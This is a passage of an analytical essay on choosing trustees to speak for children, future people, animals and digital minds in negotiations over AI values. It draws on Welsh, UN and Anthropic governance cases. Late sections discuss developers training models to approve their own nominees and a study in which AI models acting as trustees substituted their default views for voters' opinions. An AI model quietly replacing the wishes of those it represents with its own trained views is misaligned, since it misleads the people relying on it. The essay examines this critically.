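None of these studies compares different ways of choosing the advocate. The Chilean trial suggests that a trustee with enough time and expert help can do a lot for a child, and that an appointing body could weaken a trustee by giving her 300 clients.

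A trial in Indiana comes closer to testing whether children accept their representatives. *The Causal Impact of Legal Representation for Foster Youth* (Kroeger, 2023) describes a plan to enrol about 600 children aged 12 or over and randomly offer half of them a lawyer who argues for what they say they want. Each child who gets a lawyer signs an agreement accepting that lawyer. The trial is due to run until 2029. Its main measure is whether the children find permanent homes, so it may reveal less about whether they felt their lawyer had represented them.

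### How children helped choose a commissioner in Wales

An American foster child may be able to accept or refuse a lawyer, but she seldom picks one from several candidates. In Wales, children take part in choosing the Children's Commissioner, who promotes the rights and welfare of all children in the country. The First Minister makes the appointment, for seven years, but the law requires him to take into account children's views of the candidates interviewed, as well as the advice of any selection panel. Welsh Parliament's *Pre-appointment hearing report* (2021) describes how this worked when Rocio Cifuentes was chosen:

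1. At two workshops, children and young people named the three qualities they most wanted. These were an understanding nature, the ability to stand up for all children in Wales, and excellent communication and listening skills.
2. Twenty-seven people applied, each with one personal statement for adults and another for children. Officials and an independent member reduced them to 11.
3. Children and young people ranked the 11 personal statements. A cross-party panel chaired by a minister then shortlisted six candidates.
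4. The six gave presentations to a class of ten- and eleven-year-olds and answered their questions. Both selection panels received films of the sessions. One candidate then withdrew.
5. A young persons' panel interviewed and scored the remaining five, and judged three suitable.
6. The cross-party panel considered the children's feedback, held its own interviews and judged the same three suitable. The minister recommended Cifuentes to the First Minister, and a parliamentary committee saw no reason not to endorse her.

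The children could influence the choice at four stages but could not decide it at any. It is hard to tell how much difference they made. Both panels picked the same three of the five candidates, which would happen only one time in ten if each had picked at random. But the adults had seen the children's scores first, so they may have agreed out of respect for those scores, or because all the interviewers could see who was good. The best test of the children's influence would be whom they preferred among the final three, which the committee's report doesn't record.

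In an earlier attempt in 2014, politicians and young people interviewed candidates for Welsh children's commissioner, but nobody got the job. BBC News' *Panel fails to appoint new Welsh children's commissioner* reports that the panel couldn't agree, while the government blamed a cabinet reshuffle. This case therefore shows even less clearly what happens when people disagree.

Adults also controlled the pool of candidates, as officials had rejected 16 of the 27 applicants before any child ranked a statement. The government then made the appointment. It also funds the office, although the commissioner's job includes scrutinising the government. The committee recommended that parliament make the appointment instead. Cifuentes's predecessor, Sally Holland, had repeatedly asked for this, as had the commissioner before her.

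### Acceptance now and judgement later

Byskov and Hyams use hypothetical acceptance, meaning whether someone could reasonably be expected to approve of a representative, only where people can't be asked. An appointing body can introduce a fourteen-year-old to a candidate, so it should ask whether she approves rather than guess. For a baby, it still has to use the hypothetical test. One trustee for all children would therefore need to pass tests of both actual and hypothetical approval.

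Consulting older children isn't enough to represent younger ones. A sixteen-year-old may want fewer restrictions on what an AI will discuss, while the same restrictions protect a six-year-old. The Welsh process included primary-school pupils as well as a young persons' panel. That is better than letting confident teenagers speak for everyone under eighteen, but babies still depended on other people's judgement.

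Children can also judge a trustee later. The pupils who questioned the Welsh candidates in 2021 will be about eighteen when the commissioner's seven-year term ends. If asked, they could compare her record with what she told them in class.

Crane and colleagues did something like this in Ohio, in discussions with 21 college students who had grown up in foster care. Many wished they had had more say in court and in decisions about where they lived, and wanted adults to believe them when they reported abuse. Files might not record such complaints, since the adults who ignored them also wrote the files. But the students came from a support programme at one college, so they don't represent former foster children who left school early or ended up in prison.

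Later approval is imperfect evidence too. Someone raised under a strict rule may defend it because she has never known anything else. She may also condemn a decision that turned out badly but was sensible at the time.

### Choosing a children's trustee for an AI negotiation

Much of the Welsh process would work for an AI value negotiation. Children of different ages could question the candidates without the developer in the room, and the appointing body could publish the children's scores before it chose. It could also let the children veto candidates they judged unsuitable. The veto would matter only when the adults wanted someone the children had rejected. In Wales it would have ruled out two of the five finalists, and the adults considered only the other three suitable anyway.

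The trustee would also need to know whether to argue for children's wishes or their interests. Suppose the parties are debating whether an AI should alert a parent when a thirteen-year-old says she has been hurting herself. She might want it kept secret, while a trustee might think her parents could get her help, unless they are the reason she is doing it. California's combination seems the best model. The trustee would argue for what he or she thought best for children, but would also have to report what they said and why. If many say they would stop confiding in the AI, requiring it to alert parents could leave them with nobody to tell.

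A trustee for children couldn't simply follow her clients' instructions, as a lawyer with one client can, because millions of children would give conflicting instructions and someone would have to decide which to follow. The family-court guardian is only a partial model, because he makes recommendations to a judge with no stake in the outcome. A trustee in a negotiation has to win concessions from parties whose own interests are at stake, so she needs the undivided loyalty that a court required of the asbestos victims' representative.

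A developer can also influence children's acceptance of a trustee more easily than a judge's. Children may already like the developer's chatbot and trust the people who made it, and by the time they are old enough to judge the trustee, they may have been getting advice from the chatbot for ten years. An independent body should therefore recruit and interview the children, and later ask young adults who had used different AI systems, or none, what they thought of the rules.

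The appointing body needn't wait ten years to start. An eighteen-year-old in 2026 was about fourteen when ChatGPT came out, so she can already say which rules protected her and which she easily got around. She would be a useful member of the selection panel, though today's four-year-olds will grow up with very different systems.

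## Appointment by United Nations bodies

Wales can choose a commissioner for Welsh children, but the same chatbot may answer children in Cardiff, Lagos and Jakarta. If one trustee is to speak for all of them, the United Nations (UN) is a natural place to look for a body to appoint that trustee. The UN has had a committee on children's rights for decades, and in 2026 it appointed 40 experts to study AI. But governments made the final choice of both the committee's members and the experts, and some of those governments would probably be parties to a negotiation over an AI's values.

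### How states elect the Committee on the Rights of the Child

The Committee's 18 members examine whether countries comply with the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Each country that has joined the Convention can nominate one of its own nationals. Every two years, these countries meet in New York and elect half of the members by secret ballot for four-year terms. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an advocacy group, explains that members must have recognised competence in human rights and that, although states elect them, they serve in a personal capacity.

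In May 2024, 17 candidates stood for nine seats, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2024). Each needed 95 votes to win, a majority of the 189 countries voting. The nine winners got between 112 and 142 votes, and the closest losing candidate, from Nigeria, got 86. Competition was much tougher in some regions than in others. Four of the ten African candidates won, while the UN's Asia-Pacific group had only one candidate, from Bhutan.

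In June 2026, 16 countries nominated candidates for the other nine seats, according to a government press release carried by the news agency Trend. Bernama's *Malaysian Candidate Elected As Member Of The UN Committee* (2026) reports that Malaysia's candidate, a former member of the Committee, came first with 136 votes. Azerbaijan's candidate, a doctoral student at a British university, won 130. He may know the subject very well, but the totals don't show whether voters compared the two candidates' experience.

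Governments can also treat a committee member's seat as their own. When Thuwayba Al Barwani won a second term in the same election, Oman's Foreign Ministry announced in *Oman re-elected as member of UN Committee* (2026) that the Sultanate of Oman had won the seat.

Other UN elections give voters even less choice. GQUAL Campaign's *2026 Elections for the United Nations Committee* (2026) reports that three months before the 2026 election for the committee on disability rights, states had nominated only 11 people for nine seats. Voters choosing from that list could reject only two candidates, however weak the others were.

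### What studies found about the members

Carraro (2019), in *Electing the Experts*, used a survey and 40 interviews to study the UN's human-rights treaty committees, including the one on children's rights. The rules on appointment are vague, so governments can choose candidates as they like. Britain advertises the position in major newspapers. Other governments are less open about how they choose and sometimes nominate people closely tied to them, according to *When states elect the experts*, Maastricht University's summary of the research. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Who Picks the Judges?*, a study of nominations in 22 countries, describes a similar problem in regional human-rights courts and commissions.

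Governments also trade votes with each other. One might support another's candidate for the children's committee in return for help in an election it cares about more, and then neither has much reason to ask which candidate would do most for children.

Carraro found the level of independent expertise on the committees "surprisingly high". One of the main reasons is that they decide by consensus, which keeps members' more partisan recommendations out of the final text. For example, in 2018 the chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, a former Egyptian ambassador, made anti-abortion statements that contradicted part of a document the Committee was adopting. His views were probably in the minority and apparently didn't get into the document.

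This finding is encouraging, but it rests largely on the opinions of people involved in the system. A short review of the research, foraus' *How independent are independent human rights experts?*, also concludes that members keep some independence, but cites a study in which allies of the United States tended to get more favorable reviews from the UN's committee against torture. Those countries may treat prisoners better, so the pattern alone doesn't prove bias.

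Members of the children's committee have annoyed at least one powerful state. After the 2024 vote, Russia's delegate accused the Committee of political bias and of exceeding its mandate, and said his country did not intend to follow its recommendations. He also complained that child delegates had taken the podium at the launch of the Committee's advice on children and the environment, so that states could not speak. The Committee had consulted children widely on that advice, with 12 advisers aged 11 to 17 and 16,331 contributions from children in 121 countries. But children neither nominate nor elect the Committee's members, so they have less influence over who is appointed than the Welsh pupils who ranked candidates.

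Consensus would work less well for trustees who have to bargain than for a committee writing a report. The committee's other members can refuse to include what a biased member wants, but a biased trustee could use consensus to block the other trustees' demands in a negotiation. A developer's nominee could do this as one of two trustees in an arrangement modelled on the Whanganui River's.

### How the UN chose 40 experts on AI

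The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel writes an annual report that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its members do not represent children, animals, future people or any other voiceless party, but it is relevant to appointing trustees as an example of how an international body picks people for work on AI.

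The selection had four main steps:

1. The UN invited applications and considered more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.
2. Two UN agencies, for telecommunications (ITU) and for education, science and culture (UNESCO), reviewed the candidates together with the UN's office for digital technologies, as Particle News' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports.
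3. On 4 February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* describes the list as balanced by region and gender.
4. On 12 February the General Assembly appointed all 40, for three years.

The United States requested a vote on the list, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted for the list, and the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

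The American delegate objected to the panel itself, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said that this expert helped run a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

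| | Committee on the Rights of the Child | Scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nominator | Each candidate's own government | The Secretary-General, after reviews by UN bodies |
| Selection rule | Secret ballot on each candidate | Vote on the whole list |
| Appointing body | Countries that have joined the Convention | The General Assembly |
| Candidates per seat | About 1.8 (2026) | About 65 |

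A government can keep its nationals off the children's committee by not nominating them, but governments had no such veto over the AI panel. The Assembly appointed everyone on the list, including two people from the United States, despite the American objection. The lack of a veto would be valuable in choosing a trustee, because the person best able to speak for children in a country may be someone its government dislikes.

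But because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine couldn't reject one person without rejecting the other 39. The Secretary-General and the officials who advised him had turned away more than 98% of the candidates, and the Assembly accepted everyone they chose. This shifted control over the panel's membership from states to UN officials. The Secretary-General isn't independent of governments either, since they appoint him.

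### The envoy for future generations

In September 2024 UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised only to "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy. This did not oblige anyone to act. Similar proposals go back to the Brundtland Commission's work on sustainable development in 1987. On 7 October 2024 the UN announced that there would be an envoy, and United Nations University expected the appointment "quite soon".

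The UN has not made the promised appointment. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the budget committee, which member states lead, declined to fund the post in June 2025. UN staff still finished the job description and a budget proposal by July, but the proposed budget for 2026 did not include the post. The UN's *Paragraph 32(a)*, which tracks progress on the promise, says the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and UN80, its programme of reforms and cuts. The General Assembly has since set up an informal working group, chaired by Jamaica and New Zealand, to look at the wider questions.

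The children's committee is also short of money. In 2024 it had a backlog of 78 country reports, and the cancellation of a preparatory meeting threatened to delay them further. The United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that an envoy would be most useful during the cuts, because she could push for reforms that go beyond short-term fixes. This is reasonable, but governments looking for savings can easily cut a post that nobody holds yet.

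The Knesset had a commissioner for five years before it left the post empty, whereas the UN has not appointed anyone. The UN had agreed on the need to protect future generations, and Guterres wanted to make an appointment, but he could not do so without funding. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor may have to decide whether to try again.

### How the UN keeps organisations waiting

Campaigning organisations need consultative status to take part in much of the UN's work. Democracy Without Borders explains that this status lets them enter UN premises, attend meetings and deal with UN bodies. The Economic and Social Council grants it on the recommendation of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, which has 19 member states.

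A state on this committee can keep an applicant out without voting against it, by asking questions. The committee postpones its decision until it has an answer, and then the same state or another can ask something else. APC, an international network of organisations that work on internet access and rights, says that some members do this for years, with questions that go beyond what the rules require, and calls the delays "de facto rejections". States probably find delay more convenient than a formal rejection, which they would have to defend.

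In January 2026 the UN NGO Committee had 618 applications, of which 381 had been deferred from earlier sessions, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*. When it resumed later in the year, 361 of its 463 applications were deferred ones, according to a United Nations transcript. In June, fundsforNGOs' *UN NGO Committee Approves Just 5% of Deferred Consultative Status Applications* (2026) reported that the committee had approved only 5% of deferred applications.

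One organisation's application had been pending since January 2018. The Philippines, which isn't a member of the committee, took the floor to claim that the organisation had lost its legal registration and to question its leadership. The committee asked the organisation to respond, which delayed its application for the ninth year in a row, according to an account published by HPA Center.

Some questions are legitimate, since governments do set up fake organisations and the committee should look for them. But organisations that have answered every question also face repeated delays. *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs, 2026) reports that the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs and 125 other organisations wrote to the UN in March 2026 to complain about these delays.

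The next committee may be no better. In April 2026, 20 states stood for its 19 seats. ISHR had scored all 20 on eight criteria, such as their record on the committee and whether they promote freedom for civil society, and 12 met none of them. Since only one candidate could lose, at least 11 of the 19 winners met none of the criteria.

If the UN let accredited organisations nominate trustees for an AI value negotiation, these 19 states would help decide who could nominate, much as the Zürich authorities had to decide which animal-protection organisations counted. If a charity for farmed animals applied for accreditation, a country that exports a lot of meat could ask for a list of the charity's donors at one session and for details of its foreign projects at the next. The parties might settle the AI's values before the charity had satisfied every state.

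### Whether only an international body can speak across borders

The main argument for appointment by the UN is that a trustee appointed by one country has no authority outside it. People elsewhere had no part in choosing her, and she may favour her compatriots even if she tries not to, as the experiments with Japanese and Chinese participants suggest. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, so it can at least claim to have heard from all of them.

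One government would also struggle to control the appointment. A state that wants a compliant trustee for children would have to persuade more than 90 other states to vote for her, and its rivals may prefer someone who will stand up to it.

But rivalry between governments protects a voiceless party only when they disagree, and a vote among 189 of them won't cancel out the interests they share. They all have to deal with present citizens before future ones, and many would like an AI that treats official statements as true. Suppose the parties are discussing whether an AI should explain a banned protest movement to a fifteen-year-old who asks about it. Governments that ban such movements could vote for a children's trustee who thinks children should be kept away from politics, and they might sincerely call this child protection.

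If states are parties to the negotiation and also elect the trustee, no judge has to approve their choice, whereas Imerys needed a judge's approval for the opponent it proposed.

The UN's claim to speak for everyone is also weaker in practice. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, voted against even a scientific panel with no power over AI companies, which the UN approved by 117 votes to 2. Its government is unlikely to be more welcoming to a UN trustee with a mandate to demand concessions from those companies. Under Rehfeld's account, a trustee needs the recognition of the other negotiators, and a large UN majority doesn't secure it if the country where they work votes against.

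The UN does not seem to be the only way to appoint trustees across borders. Several national commissioners could choose a joint trustee, or a jury drawn by lot from many countries could interview candidates. These bodies would have less official standing than the UN, but they would be easier to keep independent of the negotiating states. The UN may still be the best place to confirm an appointment that someone else has prepared.

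Animals and digital minds fit the UN's system least well because they lack the nationality that usually gives a child at least one government with some responsibility for her. The nearest equivalent for a digital mind would be the government of the country where its developer is based, which may want to protect the developer.

### Regional quotas, vetting and open calls

Regional quotas are meant to stop a few countries or regions from taking most of the seats, but they can also remove competition. The UN's Human Rights Council, whose members are states, divides its seats among five regional groups. ISHR's *UN Human Rights Council membership reshuffled in wholly uncompetitive 'election'* reports that in an election for 14 seats, every group put up exactly as many candidates as it had seats to fill, so no seat was contested. A quota would work better if each region had to nominate at least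 two people per seat.

States electing the children's committee must consider regional balance but don't have to achieve it. Judging by the nationalities of the members elected in 2024 and 2026, the Asia-Pacific group will have three of the 18 members from March 2027, while Eastern Europe, which has far fewer children, will have four. (Child Rights Connect's *Committee Elections* counts two from Asia-Pacific, but Bhutan, Malaysia and Oman each have a member.) A quota based on where children live would change this, but it would not guarantee that anyone spoke well for them.

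Region can also be the wrong thing to balance. The International Disability Alliance's *CRPD Elections at COSP19* reports that the 2026 election to the disability committee improved the balance of regions and of men and women, but left gaps in the kinds of disability represented. For a children's trustee, having grown up poor or in care might matter more than their home region.

Independent vetting of UN candidates is mostly informal. Child Rights Connect, a network of children's organisations, sends candidates for the children's committee a questionnaire and asks them to record a video, which it publishes. GQUAL Campaign's *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* describes a public discussion in 2026 in which nine candidates for the Human Rights Committee answered questions. Such vetting gives conscientious governments better information, but other governments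 can ignore it, as they ignored ISHR's scores in April. Vetters need the power to keep unsuitable candidates off the ballot, and there must be enough candidates that governments still have a choice after a rejection.

An open call can widen the choice of candidates. The EU's advisory board on climate change uses an open selection procedure for its 15 members and allows no more than two from the same country, according to *The Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Boards on Climate Change*. The AI panel's call attracted more than 2,600 people, while governments found 16 for the children's committee. These figures don't show that an open call produces better members, and nobody seems to have compared committees chosen in the two ways. The AI panel is also too new to judge by its work.

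For an AI trustee, the most promising arrangement combines parts of both UN systems. Anyone could apply, and a vetting group with no government or company members would draw up a shortlist of perhaps five people from different regions. States without a seat in the negotiation would then vote on each person by secret ballot, as states do for the children's committee, so they could reject one candidate without rejecting them all. The budget for the trustee's whole term should be deposited before the vote, since governments blocked the envoy for future generations without having to object to any candidate.

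## Appointment by an AI developer, and the case of digital minds

An AI developer can appoint a trustee much faster than the United Nations can, because it doesn't need the votes of 95 governments and can pay the trustee out of its own budget. Anthropic already has a group of trustees, and it chose the first members. These trustees choose directors and don't bargain over Claude's values, but they are an example of how a developer might set up such a body and how much control the developer might keep.

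### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

Stockholders normally elect a company's directors, and can remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this leaves out people who have no contract with the company. Customers and suppliers can negotiate a price, but the general public can't charge a company for the risks it creates. Neither can animals or future people, who also have no way to complain.

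Anthropic therefore issued a special class of shares to a trust with five seats. The shares pay no dividends, but they let the trustees elect and remove some directors. At first this meant one director out of five. The number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

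Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Trustees serve one-year terms and hold no financial stake in the company. They elect new trustees themselves, "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of one such appointment.

Only Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, remains from the original five trustees. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026 (NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*). The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, whose appointment Anthropic announced on 21 October 2026 (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight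 body*). He filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, leaving one seat empty.

The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, but none of the current four made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

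Anthropic's board directly picked only one of these four, so the company's influence over membership has weakened with time. It still has some influence, because the first trustees chose their successors and a candidate whom Anthropic firmly opposed during the consultation would probably not be appointed. Trustees also serve one-year terms, so each needs her colleagues' support every year to stay on.

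The fourth recent appointee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026, when two founding trustees finished their terms (CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*). Within nine months he had left to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations.

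This doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee, and he seems well qualified for both posts. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The asbestos representatives who went on to work for the trusts they had negotiated had a similar reason. The ban on holding a financial stake doesn't cover a salary that starts after the trustee steps down. If a trustee has to bargain with the developer, barring them from working for it until several years after their term ends would be worth losing a few candidates.

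### What the company and its owners keep

The board now has seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust elects four directors, common shareholders elect two, and investors with preferred shares elect one. As of early October 2026, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, electing a co-founder of Netflix, a former White House official and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

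The empty seat left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. The Trust therefore had no working majority during the vacancy. The trustees themselves had the power to fill the seat, whereas in Israel politicians left a post empty to get rid of a commissioner.

Later that month Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the Trust will elect a majority of the board. It also describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

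Because the Trust controls most of the board, the stock exchange doesn't require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Such committees usually propose candidates for the board, so Amodei, a co-founder, will probably have a say in whom it proposes.

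A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power. Anthropic explains that the Trust is an experiment and that few people get such a design right the first time, which is a fair reason to have some way to amend it. However, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the company has not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The Trust's governing agreement is still not public, as loops notes. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

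The trustees can still make a difference, because overruling them would take a coordinated effort and would probably embarrass a company that advertises their independence. But this protection is like the Hungarian commissioner's place in the constitution, which helped him only until his opponents had enough votes to rewrite it.

The Trust's charge is the long-term benefit of humanity. It doesn't represent digital minds, and nobody has asked the trustees to argue for Claude's interests against Anthropic's. The law requires the company's directors to consider the interests of "those materially affected" by its conduct. Someone could argue that this includes an AI model if the model has interests, but the model would still have no trustee to represent it. Future people fit the Trust's charge better, though it also covers everyone alive now.

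### A developer or an outsider as the appointing body

When Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude to comment on the constitution, the company chose which models to ask, and its staff decided what to do with the answers.

A developer would have some advantages in appointing a digital mind's trustee. Its staff know how they trained the system, and they can let the trustee examine it. The developer could also copy the Trust's selection rule by choosing the first trustees and letting them choose the rest. But the developer sells the system's work, so it would bear most of the burden if a trustee asked for limits on retraining or for a model's right to refuse certain tasks. It would be choosing its own opponent, as Imerys did when it hired a representative for future talc victims, and no judge would have to approve the choice.

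An outside body, such as a court or a public agency, has less to lose from a demanding trustee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman give another reason to involve one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that an owner could create, mistreat, copy or delete digital minds inside a private computer without anyone noticing. They suggest that society may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. (They put forward all their proposals tentatively.)

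The Zürich animal advocate could act only on cases he knew about, and an outside trustee for digital minds would have the same problem. Bostrom and Shulman's idea of using a digital mind as an inspector might help. It could inspect the hardware with full access, report any crimes and then discard its memories so that no trade secrets leaked. All parties could check its source code beforehand. Until something like this exists, an outside trustee would have to rely largely on what the developer chose to show her.

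### Why a model's choice of trustee is weak evidence

AI systems can talk, so they could also choose a trustee themselves. But the developer trained them, and that training may influence their choice.

Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad for a model. A model that judged freely might approve of 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. Its approval would then raise the chance that the candidate is good from 50% to 80%.

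Now suppose the developer has trained the model to approve of the developer's own nominees, and that this training determines the model's answer in 90% of cases, while the model judges freely in the other 10%. It will approve of 98% of good nominees (90% plus 8%) and 92% of bad ones (90% plus 2%), so its approval raises the chance that a nominee is good from 50% to only about 52%.

A refusal is more informative than an approval. The model refuses 2% of good nominees and 8% of bad ones, so a nominee it refuses has only a 20% chance of being good, the same as without the training. AI systems could therefore have a veto over the developer's nominees, like the veto suggested for children, even if their approval counted for little. The veto would be less useful against other people's nominees, because a developer could train its model to refuse outsiders.

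Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar view about consent in general. They hold that if an AI system can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they don't think consent is enough to protect even a system as capable as a human adult, because its maker may have engineered the consent. They also advise against making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would say they were glad to exist. A trustee who followed this advice would have to look for signs of misery herself rather than just report that her client was satisfied.

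### Copies and headcounts

Copying would still be a problem even if every model's stated preferences were accurate. Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify "one-person-one-vote democracy" or regulate the creation of such minds.

Suppose three developers run 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 copies of their models. If each copy had a vote, the first developer's model could choose the trustee alone. The second developer could reverse the result by starting another 400,000 copies on the day of the vote. Giving one vote to each model would encourage developers to release slightly different versions. One vote per developer would prevent that but would amount to an election among companies.

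Most of those votes would add little information anyway, since 600,000 copies with the same training would probably give similar answers about a candidate.

The number of copies may still affect how much is at stake. In Bostrom and Shulman's view, running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If that is right, a rule that made one copy's work unpleasant would be far worse when a million copies did it. The trustee could make this argument to the other parties, and they could give it weight in the bargain without having to let the copies elect her by headcount.

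### Political rights for AI systems

An AI system with political rights could vote or negotiate for itself and might not need a trustee. One of Bostrom and Shulman's principles is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. This principle is a strong argument for giving AI systems political rights, although Bostrom and Shulman don't propose votes for all of them. Anyone who accepts it will find it hard to explain why a digital mind that can reason, plan and suffer as a citizen does should have a guardian rather than a vote.

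Other arguments are prudential. Some AI systems may become able to help or harm people greatly, and under some contract theories of morality this gives their interests extra weight. Such systems also seem more likely to cooperate with a scheme that offers them a fair share of the benefits than with one that offers them nothing.

The main objection is that a company that makes voters could capture the vote by making as many as it needs. Supporters of political rights can reply that the law could limit the votes of copies without denying that each copy matters. Bostrom and Shulman allow such limits on illegally produced copies. They also suggest that closely related copies may have collective rights and responsibilities, and under such a rule 600,000 copies could share one vote.

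These replies address the number of votes, but even a single shared vote comes from a mind whose maker shaped its opinions. Supporters can answer, with Bostrom and Shulman, that designing an AI to have specific motivations isn't generally wrong. That seems a reasonable defence of creating such a mind, but it is a weaker defence of counting its vote in a negotiation with its maker, particularly if the maker can retrain it just beforehand. One could require a period without retraining before a system gained political rights, but the system would begin that period with the character its maker had given it.

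For now, a trustee looks like the safer choice, provided that her judgments aren't final. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that the systems can be compensated later for restrictions placed on them. An independent body could also ask the preserved systems how well their trustee had served them, once people are better at interpreting the answers.

### An AI model as the trustee

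An AI model could also serve as trustee for another party, such as hens or people born in 2150. It could read every draft clause at once, and an appointing body could first test it on thousands of imaginary negotiations, which no human candidate would agree to.

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how models behave when they judge what is good for someone. They used an AI model to write 100 biographies of imaginary Americans and asked four models how each person should vote on policies across 20 topics. Experts disagree on 15 of these topics, such as immigration, and have a fairly stable consensus on the other five, such as the safety of genetically modified organisms. The study also included an opposite version of each proposal, to check that the models weren't simply responding to the wording.

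As a delegate, each model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote. In one version of this test, the trustee scored each option from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then multiplied the score for period t (counting from 0) by α^t and added up the results. When α is 1, all 30 years count equally, and a lower α gives less weight to later years.

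For example, suppose a model scores a yes vote at 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70, and a no vote at 60, 60, 50, 50, 50 and 50. With α at 1, yes wins by 360 to 320. With α at 0.5, no wins by about 113 to 95, so whoever sets α can change the vote without changing the forecasts.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model about every policy without giving it a biography, to get its default view. On the contested topics, the trustee votes moved towards that default view when the long term carried heavy weight.

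| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%. The change was greatest for imaginary Republicans and people on low incomes, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. On topics with an expert consensus, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

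On the topics behind the second result, every model's default view already agreed with the experts, so a model that replaced the voter's opinions with its own would have produced the same improvement. The results therefore don't show that a model will reach the right answer when its default view is wrong.

The experiment can't show how well a model would represent animals or future people. The voters were imaginary, but they were adult Americans with opinions that a model could try to predict. A model can't make an equivalent prediction for a hen, so there is no delegate's vote to compare with the trustee's. Even on meat consumption, one of the contested topics, the models considered what was good for the voter, not the animal. The forecasts also stopped after 30 years, so they left out anyone born in 2150. The models are now old by the standards of the field.

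The experiment does suggest a risk that a model speaking for hens would mostly express whatever view of farming its developer had trained into it. Experts can say a good deal about what hurts a hen, but they disagree about how much her pain should count against cheaper food. Most of a trustee's hard decisions for animals will involve contested questions like this, on which the models in the experiment moved towards their default views. That shift would be hard to detect in a model speaking for hens.

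The instructions matter as much as the model, since the same four models voted very differently in the two roles. If a developer let animal charities choose the model but wrote the instructions itself, it would keep much of the control. It would be safer to give a human trustee several models from different companies as advisers, so that she could see where they disagreed and ask why.

### Moret's proposal to do without a trustee

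The philosopher Adrià Moret proposes including animals and digital minds directly in the process by which an AI learns its values. If that worked, they would not need anyone to bargain for them.

*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, by Moret, starts from coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, a superintelligent AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had more time to reflect together. The standard version extrapolates only the wishes of humans who exist now. Moret would extend it to all sentient beings.

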